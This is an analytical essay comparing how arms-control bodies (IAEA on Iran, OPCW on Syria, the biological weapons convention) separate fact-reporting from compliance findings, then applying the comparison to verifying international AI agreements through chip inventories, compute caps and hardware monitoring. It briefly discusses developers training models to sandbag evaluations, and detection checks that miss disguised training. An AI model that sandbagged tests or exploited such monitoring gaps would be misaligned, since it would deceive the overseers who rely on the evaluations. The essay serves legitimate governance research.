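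Confidentiality helps explain the difference. Chalmers and Wingo point out that safeguards agreements forbid the agency to share what it learns with any other state, organization or person, although staff can give the agency's governing board what the board needs for its work. Few governments would open their enrichment plants if the measurements went to their rivals. But other governments cannot repeat the analysis without the data, so someone who has seen it must tell them what it means. The test ban treaty can leave that interpretation to states because it gives all of them the recordings.

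Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute governs what happens when something is wrong. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the procedure into five steps:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General sends the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right.
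5. The Board reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Both the staff and the governments therefore judge compliance. The statute makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but only the Board's finding has formal consequences. The Board has had a good deal of freedom in practice, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this procedure "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory. When the Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* appeared, the Board had no agreed guidelines on which failures count as non-compliance. It has also twice found Iran in non-compliance and then waited months before telling the Security Council.

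### Iran and the agency

The IAEA began investigating secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February, with Russia and China voting in favor. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the Council then adopted six resolutions demanding that Iran address concerns about its program. Several imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement suspended them, but they came back into force in September 2025.

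The present case began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi concluded in a report of 31 May 2025 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, all part of a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. Because Iran gave no credible answers, his staff could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden.

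The Board responded on 12 June with a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It noted the staff's conclusions one by one in the preamble, then itself found in the operative part that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It put off the report to the Security Council. It also published Grossi's reports on the case, so outsiders could read the reasoning but not most of the underlying data.

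Iran had a duty to explain the particles and had not done so. The Board therefore did not need to find that Iran was building a bomb, or even that the missing material still existed, and it made neither finding. Under the test ban, by contrast, an unexplained tremor does not establish a breach until somebody shows that it was nuclear.

The voting rule also helped the resolution pass, because the Board decides most matters by a majority of those present and voting. Diplomats told AFP that 19 members voted for the resolution, 3 voted against and 11 abstained (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025)). The test ban's rule of two-thirds of all members would require 24 votes on a board of 35, more than any of the Board's three main resolutions in this case received.

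Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, has published the text of a later IAEA report that supplies several of the dates below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, including nuclear sites; the United States strikes three sites on 22 June; the agency stops its inspections and later withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
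| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information about Iran's enriched uranium; Iran declares the Cairo agreement over |
| 28 February 2026 | A new war begins, with more strikes on nuclear sites |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance (21 for, 3 against, 10 abstaining) |
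| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council (23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining) |

Israel began bombing the day after the finding. An operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to have prompted it, though it may have made the attack easier to justify.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the IAEA board's September 2026 referral of Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can each veto sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over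 nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

By mid-November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but none of Iran's other nuclear facilities since the new war began. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That statement describes what the inspectors know, and it would be equally true if all the material were buried under rubble. A deputy foreign minister said the same week that Iran would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat (2026)).

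The IAEA's loss of access matters more than the old particles did. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has been unable to check.

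### How the OPCW came to name culprits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they do. Its secretariat shares more information with members than the IAEA's does. Chalmers and Wingo explain that it must routinely give members one another's declarations, as well as reports on the results of its verification work.

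Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a gas attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,400 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026). After reports of chlorine attacks in 2014, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not to identify who.

This division is clear on paper but hard to maintain in practice, because readers can infer blame from the reported facts. If investigators report that a gas cylinder fell through a roof, in a war where the rebels had no aircraft, most people will conclude that the government dropped it. Governments that want to deny this can still say, correctly, that no official body has blamed anyone.

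For two years, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW did assign blame. The Security Council created it in 2015, and it held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State responsible for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in late 2017, and the OPCW was again limited to reporting what had happened, without identifying who was responsible.

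Britain then asked the OPCW's members to give the job to their own secretariat. At a special session of the Conference in June 2018 they agreed, by 82 votes to 24. That was less than half of the 193 members, but the convention requires only two-thirds of those present and voting. The decision told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the Director-General set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do so. In its first four reports, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" the following:

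- **Ltamenah, March 2017:** The Syrian air force dropped sarin on two days and chlorine on a third.
- **Saraqib, February 2018:** A Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine.
- **Douma, April 2018:** A Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people.
- **Marea, September 2015:** Islamic State fired shells filled with mustard agent.

Syria refused to let the team in, so the team worked from samples, remains of munitions, satellite images, interviews and information about flights. It could compare the sarin samples with Syria's declared stocks, which the OPCW had analyzed before their destruction, so chemists knew the impurities that the Syrian production method left behind. Chlorine has many ordinary uses and is much harder to trace, so the evidence about aircraft and cylinders mattered more.

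The team said it had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. Even at the OPCW, where staff go furthest in naming culprits, governments decide whether a state has breached the treaty.

Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the 2018 decision in effect amended the convention by a majority vote. The legal objection was arguable, since the convention already requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapon, but a standing team with orders to name the attacker goes well beyond that. Leaving blame to the Security Council was a weak proposal in practice, because Russia had just used its veto to end the Council's own investigation.

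Russia also criticized the team for working at a distance and relying on witnesses from the opposition. Investigators learn less when they cannot visit the site, but Syria had kept them out. The dispute over Douma did more harm to the OPCW's authority, because some of the doubts came from inside. Two former inspectors challenged the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that chlorine was the likely weapon, and Russia publicized their objections. The OPCW's leadership stood by the report and said the two men had not seen all the evidence. Under the test ban's rule on attaching dissenting observations, governments would at least hear of such a disagreement from the organization rather than from a leak.

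The members acted slowly. In July 2020, three months after the report on Ltamenah, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria declared nothing new, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. According to AP (2026), no member had lost its rights before.

The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, not the loss of its vote, led Syria to open its stores. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found at sites Assad's government had never declared, and in July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, as AP reported. The discovery confirmed the secretariat's long-standing suspicion that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

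### Judging without shared data

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and no monitoring network. A small support unit organizes meetings and collects voluntary reports from members, but it is not allowed to assess whether they are complying. A government with a complaint can call a consultative meeting under Article V or go to the Security Council under Article VI. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings, and Chalmers and Wingo describe both.

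Cuba called for the first in 1997. In December 1996 it had discovered an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect that it said was new to the country. A few months earlier, a Cuban airline pilot had seen an American plane release some substance over the island. The plane was a type used for spraying crops, and Cuba accused the United States of "biological aggression".

The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke to alert the Cuban aircraft. It produced the flight manifest and the plane's specifications to show that the spray tanks were full of fuel, and suggested that storms, travelers or trade could have brought the insects.

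Eighty-one members attended the meeting. All the evidence came from the two governments in the dispute, and no neutral party had sampled Cuban fields before or after the flight. Members had a month to send in their views, and only a few included technical analysis. Only North Korea judged that the United States had broken the convention. The officials running the process reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. Cuba did not pursue the matter further.

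Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. It complained about Ukrainian laboratories that received money from the US Department of Defense under a program to reduce biological threats. It questioned how many strains of cholera and anthrax one institute kept, objected to research on diseases in bats and migratory birds, and pointed to an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. Russia submitted 23 working papers, 13 of them versions of its original questions, along with 184 pages of scanned documents. The United States said some of the material Russia had sent it earlier was too blurred to read.

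American and Ukrainian scientists and lawyers explained the projects and noted that Russia had similar research and patents. The meeting ended without consensus. Russia then proposed that the Security Council investigate. The proposal needed nine votes but got only Russia's and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A small country's foreign ministry could hardly have checked 184 pages of laboratory paperwork, though the abstainers may also have wanted to avoid offending either side.

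In both cases most governments declined to find a breach on the accuser's word alone. That is the right response to a weak accusation, but it also protects a government that really is breaking the convention. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program for years after joining. The United States raised the matter after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but no body existed that could collect samples there, and the members never ruled that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia opened some sites to American and British visitors in the 1990s under a separate agreement among the three countries, but that agreement soon collapsed.

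### Does a technical finding lead to action?

A comparison by Chalmers and Wingo suggests that a technical finding can lead more states to demand an explanation. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, the OPCW confirmed that the poison was a nerve agent of the Novichok group, and 45 states formally asked Russia to explain. In 2023, Germany asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine. The OPCW's secretariat had not yet drawn any conclusion about the agents, and only six states joined the request.

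The finding probably made it easier for states to sign, since they didn't have to rely on German laboratories alone. But the two requests differed in other ways. A nerve agent is much more alarming than tear gas, and the 45 states worded their questions so that Russia could answer without admitting that the state was involved, while Germany and its partners asked directly whether Russia had broken the rule. Neither request had settled anything when Chalmers and Wingo wrote in 2024.

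The strongest responses to chemical attacks came from governments that had their own intelligence and the means to act, and that acted on their own judgment without waiting for the OPCW. The United States struck a Syrian air base with missiles three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week after the attack on Douma, before inspectors had reached the site. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in March 2018, and the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent only in April.

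Technical findings seem to matter more for slower, collective measures. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights only after their own team had blamed its air force for chemical attacks, although the earlier joint investigation had already blamed the government for other attacks. The 87 governments that voted for the suspension probably would not have done so on the basis of American intelligence alone.

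Even so, a finding cannot overcome opposition from a state with a veto. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in both 2005 and 2025. The first finding led to sanctions because Russia and China agreed to them, and the second is unlikely to because they oppose it. The evidence also differed, but better work by the inspectors would not have changed either country's vote.

### Does it put the technical body at risk?

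Iran has punished the IAEA. After the Board's June 2025 finding, Iran announced retaliatory measures, including more enrichment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Those measures were mostly aimed at Western governments. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the bombing, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). We cannot tell whether Iran would have shut the inspectors out over the Board's finding if nobody had attacked.

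The events of November 2025 are better evidence. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Board passed another resolution and Iran responded by canceling the Cairo agreement. Governments had made the judgment, but the inspectors lost their access. Leaving the finding to states did little to protect the staff, because Iran could shut out the agency much more easily than it could hurt the governments that voted against it.

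Russia's behavior toward the OPCW supports the same conclusion. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the Skripal case and preparing to investigate Douma, but it did not gain the power to name culprits until June. After the June decision, a Russian official compared the organization to the Titanic, and Russia tried to block the budget that would fund the new team. Members passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. In November 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council.

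Attribution therefore brought the OPCW more hostility, but the organisation had already attracted some by reporting facts that were inconvenient to a powerful member. The CTBTO may also have met hostility for its reporting when it lost data from Russian stations after the explosion at Nyonoksa, though it had accused no one. How much such hostility hampers a body depends on what it needs from the state concerned. The OPCW's team could reach its conclusions from outside Syria, whereas the IAEA cannot weigh uranium in a tunnel that its inspectors are not allowed to enter.

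### When nobody can establish the cause

In several of these cases, no way of dividing reporting from judging would have produced a certain answer. Inspectors cannot tell from an insect whether a plane or a storm brought it. The dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories was largely about purpose, since a scientist may keep the same strain of anthrax to develop a vaccine or a weapon. The OPCW could identify the poison in Navalny's blood, but could not tell from that alone who had given it to him.

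Records made before the event can help. The OPCW could trace sarin to Syria partly because it had analyzed the Syrian stockpile years earlier, whereas nobody had surveyed Cuba's insects. A duty to explain can also help. The IAEA's Board treated Iran's silence about the uranium particles as a breach in itself. But such a duty works only if the accused state can answer. Iran's ambassador now calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association. The claim is convenient for Iran, but it may be partly true. If so, the Board can infer less about Iran's intentions from continued non-compliance than it could in June 2025.

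| | Test ban (not in force) | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the data** | The IDC, and any state that wants a copy | The IAEA's secretariat | The OPCW's secretariat | Individual states |
| **Who may see them** | All members | The staff, and the Board as far as it needs to | Members see declarations and inspection results, within confidentiality rules | Whoever a state chooses to show |
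| **Who characterizes the facts** | The IDC scores events on agreed tests; states judge what they were | The secretariat | The secretariat, which in Syria also names the perpetrator | Individual states |
| **Who finds a breach** | The Executive Council or the Conference, neither of which has met | The Board of Governors | The Executive Council and the Conference | No treaty body; states judge for themselves and can complain to the Security Council |

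## Can evidence about AI training be reported without judging it?

The CTBTO can leave the judging to governments partly because a seismic recording is safe to share and doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the treaty. An AI verification body's evidence would be more varied. A list of the chips in a building is about as harmless as a seismic recording, but a precise record of one training run might almost amount to a finding of breach, and its owner might refuse to let any foreign government see it.

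Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, divide the verification of large-scale AI work into tasks that come down to four questions:

- Did the developer really do what it declared?
- Does the declared work comply with the rules?
- Is anyone using a known data center for undeclared work?
- Is anyone hiding a data center?

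Only the second question asks directly about compliance. The other three are questions of fact, although an agreement might make it a breach to hide a data center at all. The evidence that bears on them comes from several places:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds it first | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Number, type, location and owner of AI chips | Chip makers and data-center operators | Inspectors could start counting now; chips that report their own location need better security |
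| Data-center locations and power use | Where large computing sites are and how much electricity they use | Power companies, satellite operators, intelligence agencies | Good for large sites, doubtful for small ones |
| Declared training runs | What a developer says it trained, and with what data, code and hardware | The developer | Easy to file, hard to check |
| Hardware records | What the chips computed, what data they exchanged, or how much current they drew | The operator, or devices that the verifier installs | Prototypes and laboratory tests |
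| Inspections and interviews | What inspectors see and what staff tell them | The verification body | Long used in other fields; uncertain against a determined state |
| Model evaluations | What a trained model does in tests | Whoever runs the tests | In use, but the science is young |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip inventories need the least interpretation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "hardware inventory report" modeled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities file with the IAEA. A data-center operator would file a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the idea as not very feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

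To check the lists, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips whose location could be verified remotely. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

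An inventory of AI chips becomes less useful as it misses more of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15%. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. They would need to, because 10,000 chips are enough for a large training run but are only 0.05% of the total.

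Satellites can find some undeclared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Electricity use can also help to estimate roughly how much computing a site does, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

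The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it is physical. A body could publish the location and size of a data center, much as the IDC publishes the location and magnitude of a tremor. But neither a photograph of the roof nor the electricity bill shows what the chips inside are computing.

### What the chips computed

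A developer could declare its training runs. Baker and colleagues envisage declarations that include the model's *weights* (its parameters after training), the data and the training code. To check a declaration, the verifier could pick random segments of the run, repeat them on separate chips and see whether the results roughly match. The two sides would first have to build computers they both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A dishonest developer might also fabricate results that pass this test, so the verifier would need further tests to catch them.

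The hardware can provide a second record of the run. Chips could sign a record of what they computed, devices on the network cables could log the data passing through, and sensors could measure the chips' electric current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, comes closest to the test ban's division of labor. It describes a method for collecting "raw evidence of compute use" and leaves the checks of correctness and compliance to a later stage.

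None of these methods is ready to use against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of chips from leading companies. If AI chips prove insecure, millions of them might have to be replaced. Network devices avoid that problem because they are separate from the chips, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

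Interviews and whistleblowing programs could start sooner because they need little new technology. A large training run also has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for Gemini. The number of witnesses may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But testimony needs much more interpretation than a chip count, because someone has to judge whether a witness is honest and understood what they saw.

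### One month on 10,000 chips

A worked example shows how far a body could get by reporting facts alone. Suppose an agreement caps any single training run at 10²⁵ operations. (The cap is invented.) Inspectors in country A find 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, that have been running for 30 days. The training compute is

number of chips × rated speed × seconds × utilization.

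*Utilization* is the share of the rated speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. With a utilization of 40%, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵.

That is just over the cap, but the inspectors don't know the utilization:

| Assumed utilization | Training compute | Against a cap of 10²⁵ |
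|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | About half the cap |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | About 4% over |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | More than 50% over |

The body could report that 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, and that a single training run on all of them would have used between 0.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations if utilization was between 20% and 60%. It would also have to state its other assumptions, such as which speed rating its staff used, because many chips run about twice as fast when they store numbers with half the precision.

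Such a report would leave governments to judge whether the cap was broken, as they judge whether a tremor reported by the IDC was a nuclear test or a mining blast. The chips might have spent half the month running an older model for users. They might have trained three small models instead of a large one. Even if they trained a single model, the run broke the cap only if utilization was above 38.6%.

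The staff could narrow the range by assuming a typical efficiency. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly achieve about 50% in training, which would put the run at 1.3 × 10²⁵ and country A in breach. An assumption of 35% would put it at 0.9 × 10²⁵ and clear A. A high assumption makes it harder to hide a training run, but it leads to false accusations against honest developers whose software is slow. A low assumption protects those developers but makes hiding a run easier. As with the IDC's screening cutoff, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that is achievable in practice and helping slow developers reach it, possibly with compensation. This would make the high assumption fairer, but it would mean giving technical help to a rival.

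A declaration would let the staff say more. Suppose A declares that it trained one model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the cap. But if the run kept all the chips busy for the whole month, utilization was only 23%. Either A's engineers used the chips inefficiently, or the chips also did other work. If the chips actually ran at 50% utilization, about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations would be unaccounted for. The body could report this gap without saying which explanation it believed. It could then repeat part of the declared run on similar chips and time it, to see whether 23% was plausible.

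The same cap would be much harder to enforce at a larger site. According to Baker and colleagues, leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. A site with 100,000 of the chips in this example could do the whole run in three days. At 40% utilization, it would do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. One percent of that is more than the cap, so a body that accounted for 99% of the site's work could still miss a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues therefore expect methods that observe chips from outside to be most useful where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

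### When the measurement is almost the verdict

Better records would narrow the range. If the body had reliable logs, it could put the run at between 1.28 and 1.32 × 10²⁵ operations. Its staff could avoid the word "breach", but everyone who read the report would compare the estimate with the limit. The test ban sets no such limit on the magnitude of tremors, so even a perfect measurement of a tremor's size leaves open whether it was an explosion and, if so, whether it was nuclear.

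A numerical cap therefore makes neutral reporting harder as the measurements improve. When the evidence is poor, the staff report a range that includes the cap, and governments decide how to interpret it. Once better evidence puts the whole range above or below the cap, the staff are in effect announcing whether Country A exceeded it. Country A would then have a strong motive to attack the staff or their methods, regardless of who had the formal power to make a finding.

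Even then, governments would have some questions to settle. If a private company carried out the run, they would have to decide whether the state was responsible. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest involvement. The agreement might also allow exceptions, such as for a run that outsiders had approved in advance. But these questions are narrower than whether a tremor was a nuclear test, and country A would probably start from the body's figure when answering them.

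Governments would also argue about what to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which can add about a third to the operations in a training run. A run that needed 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore perform 1.2 × 10²⁵, and whether it broke the cap would depend on whether repeated work counts. A developer might also train a model with 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations, pause for a month and continue with another 0.7 × 10²⁵. Each part would be under the cap, but the total for the finished model would be over it. The negotiators could settle both points in the text. If they didn't, the staff would have to settle them every time they calculated a total.

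The cap might also stop serving its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that a rule about the number of operations may not capture the policy goal of preventing harmful capabilities, and that better algorithms let developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute. States might then want rules about what a model can do.

### Rules about danger and purpose

Suppose the agreement instead forbids any model that could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. To apply this rule, the staff have to choose test tasks, decide how hard to push the model for useful answers, grade the answers, and decide what score counts as substantial help. Even if they report only that the model solved 14 of 20 tasks and leave the conclusion to governments, they have already made much of the judgment by choosing the tasks, because an easier set might have produced a score of 19.

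A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe. The testers may not have found the right way to prompt it, or a developer may have trained it to underperform in tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists such deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Earthquakes complicate the IDC's work, but they involve no deliberate deception.

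Scher and Thiergart distinguish between ensuring that the right model is tested and ensuring that the test is meaningful. Engineers can work on the first problem by checking that the tested weights match those in use. The second is harder because, according to Scher and Thiergart, the science of evaluations is still at an early stage. A body could therefore certify that a score was authentic without anyone knowing how much it meant.

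Some rules would need a political judgment as well. One hypothetical rule in Baker and colleagues' paper would halt work on a model while it posed "unmanageable security risks". Whether a risk is manageable depends partly on vaccines, police work and computer security outside the laboratory, and governments will disagree about how much risk to accept.

A ban on a type of research would raise the question of the developer's purpose. If states banned research on AI systems that improve themselves and an inspector found code that automatically tries out changes to a training program, the developer could be working toward the banned goal or trying to reduce its electricity bill. More data from the chips would not show which, just as a list of bacterial strains could not show what the Ukrainian laboratories were for.

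States can avoid part of the difficulty by writing more specific rules. They could require every developer to run a named test before releasing a model and to withhold the model if it scores above a set threshold. They could also ban listed kinds of data from training. A body can report whether a developer ran the test, what the model scored, and whether the listed data was found. Governments would make the difficult judgment when they chose the test and the threshold. But a developer could follow every rule and still build something dangerous.

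### Evidence that is too secret to share

The test-ban model also relies on every government being able to obtain the recordings. Sharing the equivalent evidence about AI would often be impossible, because a government that received a rival's model weights to judge its compliance would then have the model itself. The rival may have spent a fortune developing it. Training code and data are also valuable, and may reveal military work.

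The physical evidence is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues argue that declaring who owns which chips reveals much less than declaring what the chips do. The locations of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. An AI verification body could probably share its chip inventories with all members, though it might still have to keep its evidence about training secret. In handling that evidence, it would be more like the IAEA, whose staff interpret data that other governments cannot see.

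Researchers hope to avoid this choice with *privacy-preserving checks*, which reveal whether a developer followed a rule but almost nothing else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while both sides' most important secrets stay secure. For the cap on training compute, a check might work as follows:

1. Country A and the verification body agree on a program that adds up the operations in A's training records and compares the total with 10²⁵. Both can read the program in advance.
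2. A supplies its records in encrypted form. If the check needs confidential test questions, the body encrypts those too.
3. A secure computer decrypts the material for this program only. Neither side can see what the other has supplied.
4. The computer releases a short answer, such as "within the cap", with a digital signature that proves which program produced it.

The secure computer could be a chip with *confidential computing*, hardware features that hide data even from the machine's owner, or a separate cluster that both sides guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines while the country under inspection controls everything that leaves the building, so neither side has to trust the other with both the computation and the secrets.

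Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined. But a pilot among willing partners is a much easier test than a dispute between hostile governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan would require special verification hardware in data centers and a shared data center for the confidential checks.

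### How a yes-or-no check moves the judgment

If the secure computer outputs "over the cap", governments can only decide whether to believe it. They cannot look at the training records, try a different utilization figure or check whether the program counted repeated operations. In practice, the people who designed the program made the judgment, perhaps years before the training run.

The experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how much can depend on a check's design. Kimpson used a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to record its current for 23.4 hours. In this setting, an operator declares that the chip only answers users' requests or stands idle. The check learns what the current looks like during the declared work and raises an alarm when the current differs. It needs no examples of forbidden training, so its designers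 don't have to predict every way an operator might disguise it.

Two earlier studies that Kimpson describes took the other approach and used examples to teach a program to recognize AI training. They reached accuracies of 97% and 98%, but the detection rate fell as low as 43% for one method of disguising training that the examples did not include.

Kimpson's check depends on two sets of recordings of declared work. It uses one set to learn what normal work looks like, and the other to decide how unusual the current must be before it raises an alarm. Kimpson tried different combinations on a day of recordings that included 188 usable episodes of hidden training:

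| Work used to learn what is normal | Work used to set the alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, writing answers, idling | Writing answers, idling | Detected all 188 episodes; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Writing answers | Writing answers | Alarm on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle |
| Writing answers | Writing answers, idling | Missed all 188 episodes; no false alarms |

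The second version fails in an obvious way, since no inspector would trust an alarm that almost never stops. The third is much more dangerous, because a government that received only "no undeclared training found" could not tell it from the first. The third version had learned nothing about idling, so it rated idle periods as very unusual. The designer's rule then raised the threshold until idling no longer caused an alarm, and by that point training didn't cause one either.

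The mistake is easy to find by testing the check on recordings of ordinary, undisguised training. When Kimpson did this, the faulty version flagged 0.17% of the recordings, while the working version flagged all of them. Deliberate tampering with the reference recordings can be harder to find, because some of it would pass this test. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and it did not include an operator who adapted to the check. It is good evidence that the method deserves more work, but it shows little about how the method would perform in a real data center.

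### Can states agree on the check beforehand?

Supporters of an automatic check can reply that someone has to make a judgment at some point, and that the design stage is a good time to make it. Governments could negotiate the program, read every line and try it on training runs whose size they already know. As with the IDC's screening rules, they would do this before anyone knew whose case would come up. If governments approved both the cap and the program, a result of "over the cap" would come from applying their own rule, and the staff would have used no discretion.

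The equipment could be open to inspection as well. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple devices with public designs, identical for all parties, and letting each side take apart a random sample. A country would then have less reason to fear that a sensor in its data center was also a spying device.

This reply is fairly convincing for a numerical cap. The program would be short, and definitions could settle most of the disputes. Baker and colleagues point out that a check can release anything from a single yes or no to almost any amount of information, so it could report that the run used 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, with a margin of error and a list of assumptions. A few digits cannot reveal a model's weights, though they might help a rival estimate what the model cost. Governments would then compare the figure with the cap themselves and decide what to do about any exceptions. Secrecy makes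 the evidence behind the figure harder to share, but the body can still report the figure instead of a verdict.

The reply is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. If every government can read the test questions, developers can too, and they can prepare their models for the test. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure with secret test content. Governments could then confirm that the computer ran the test correctly, but they wouldn't know whether the test was any good. They might let a small panel of experts see the questions, but everyone else would have to trust the panel.

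Programs written in advance also handle surprises badly. A human auditor can investigate something odd, but will see more secrets in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because their memory could be wiped afterward. But both sides would have to trust the AI auditor's judgment, and its reasoning could be as hard to inspect as the model it is auditing.

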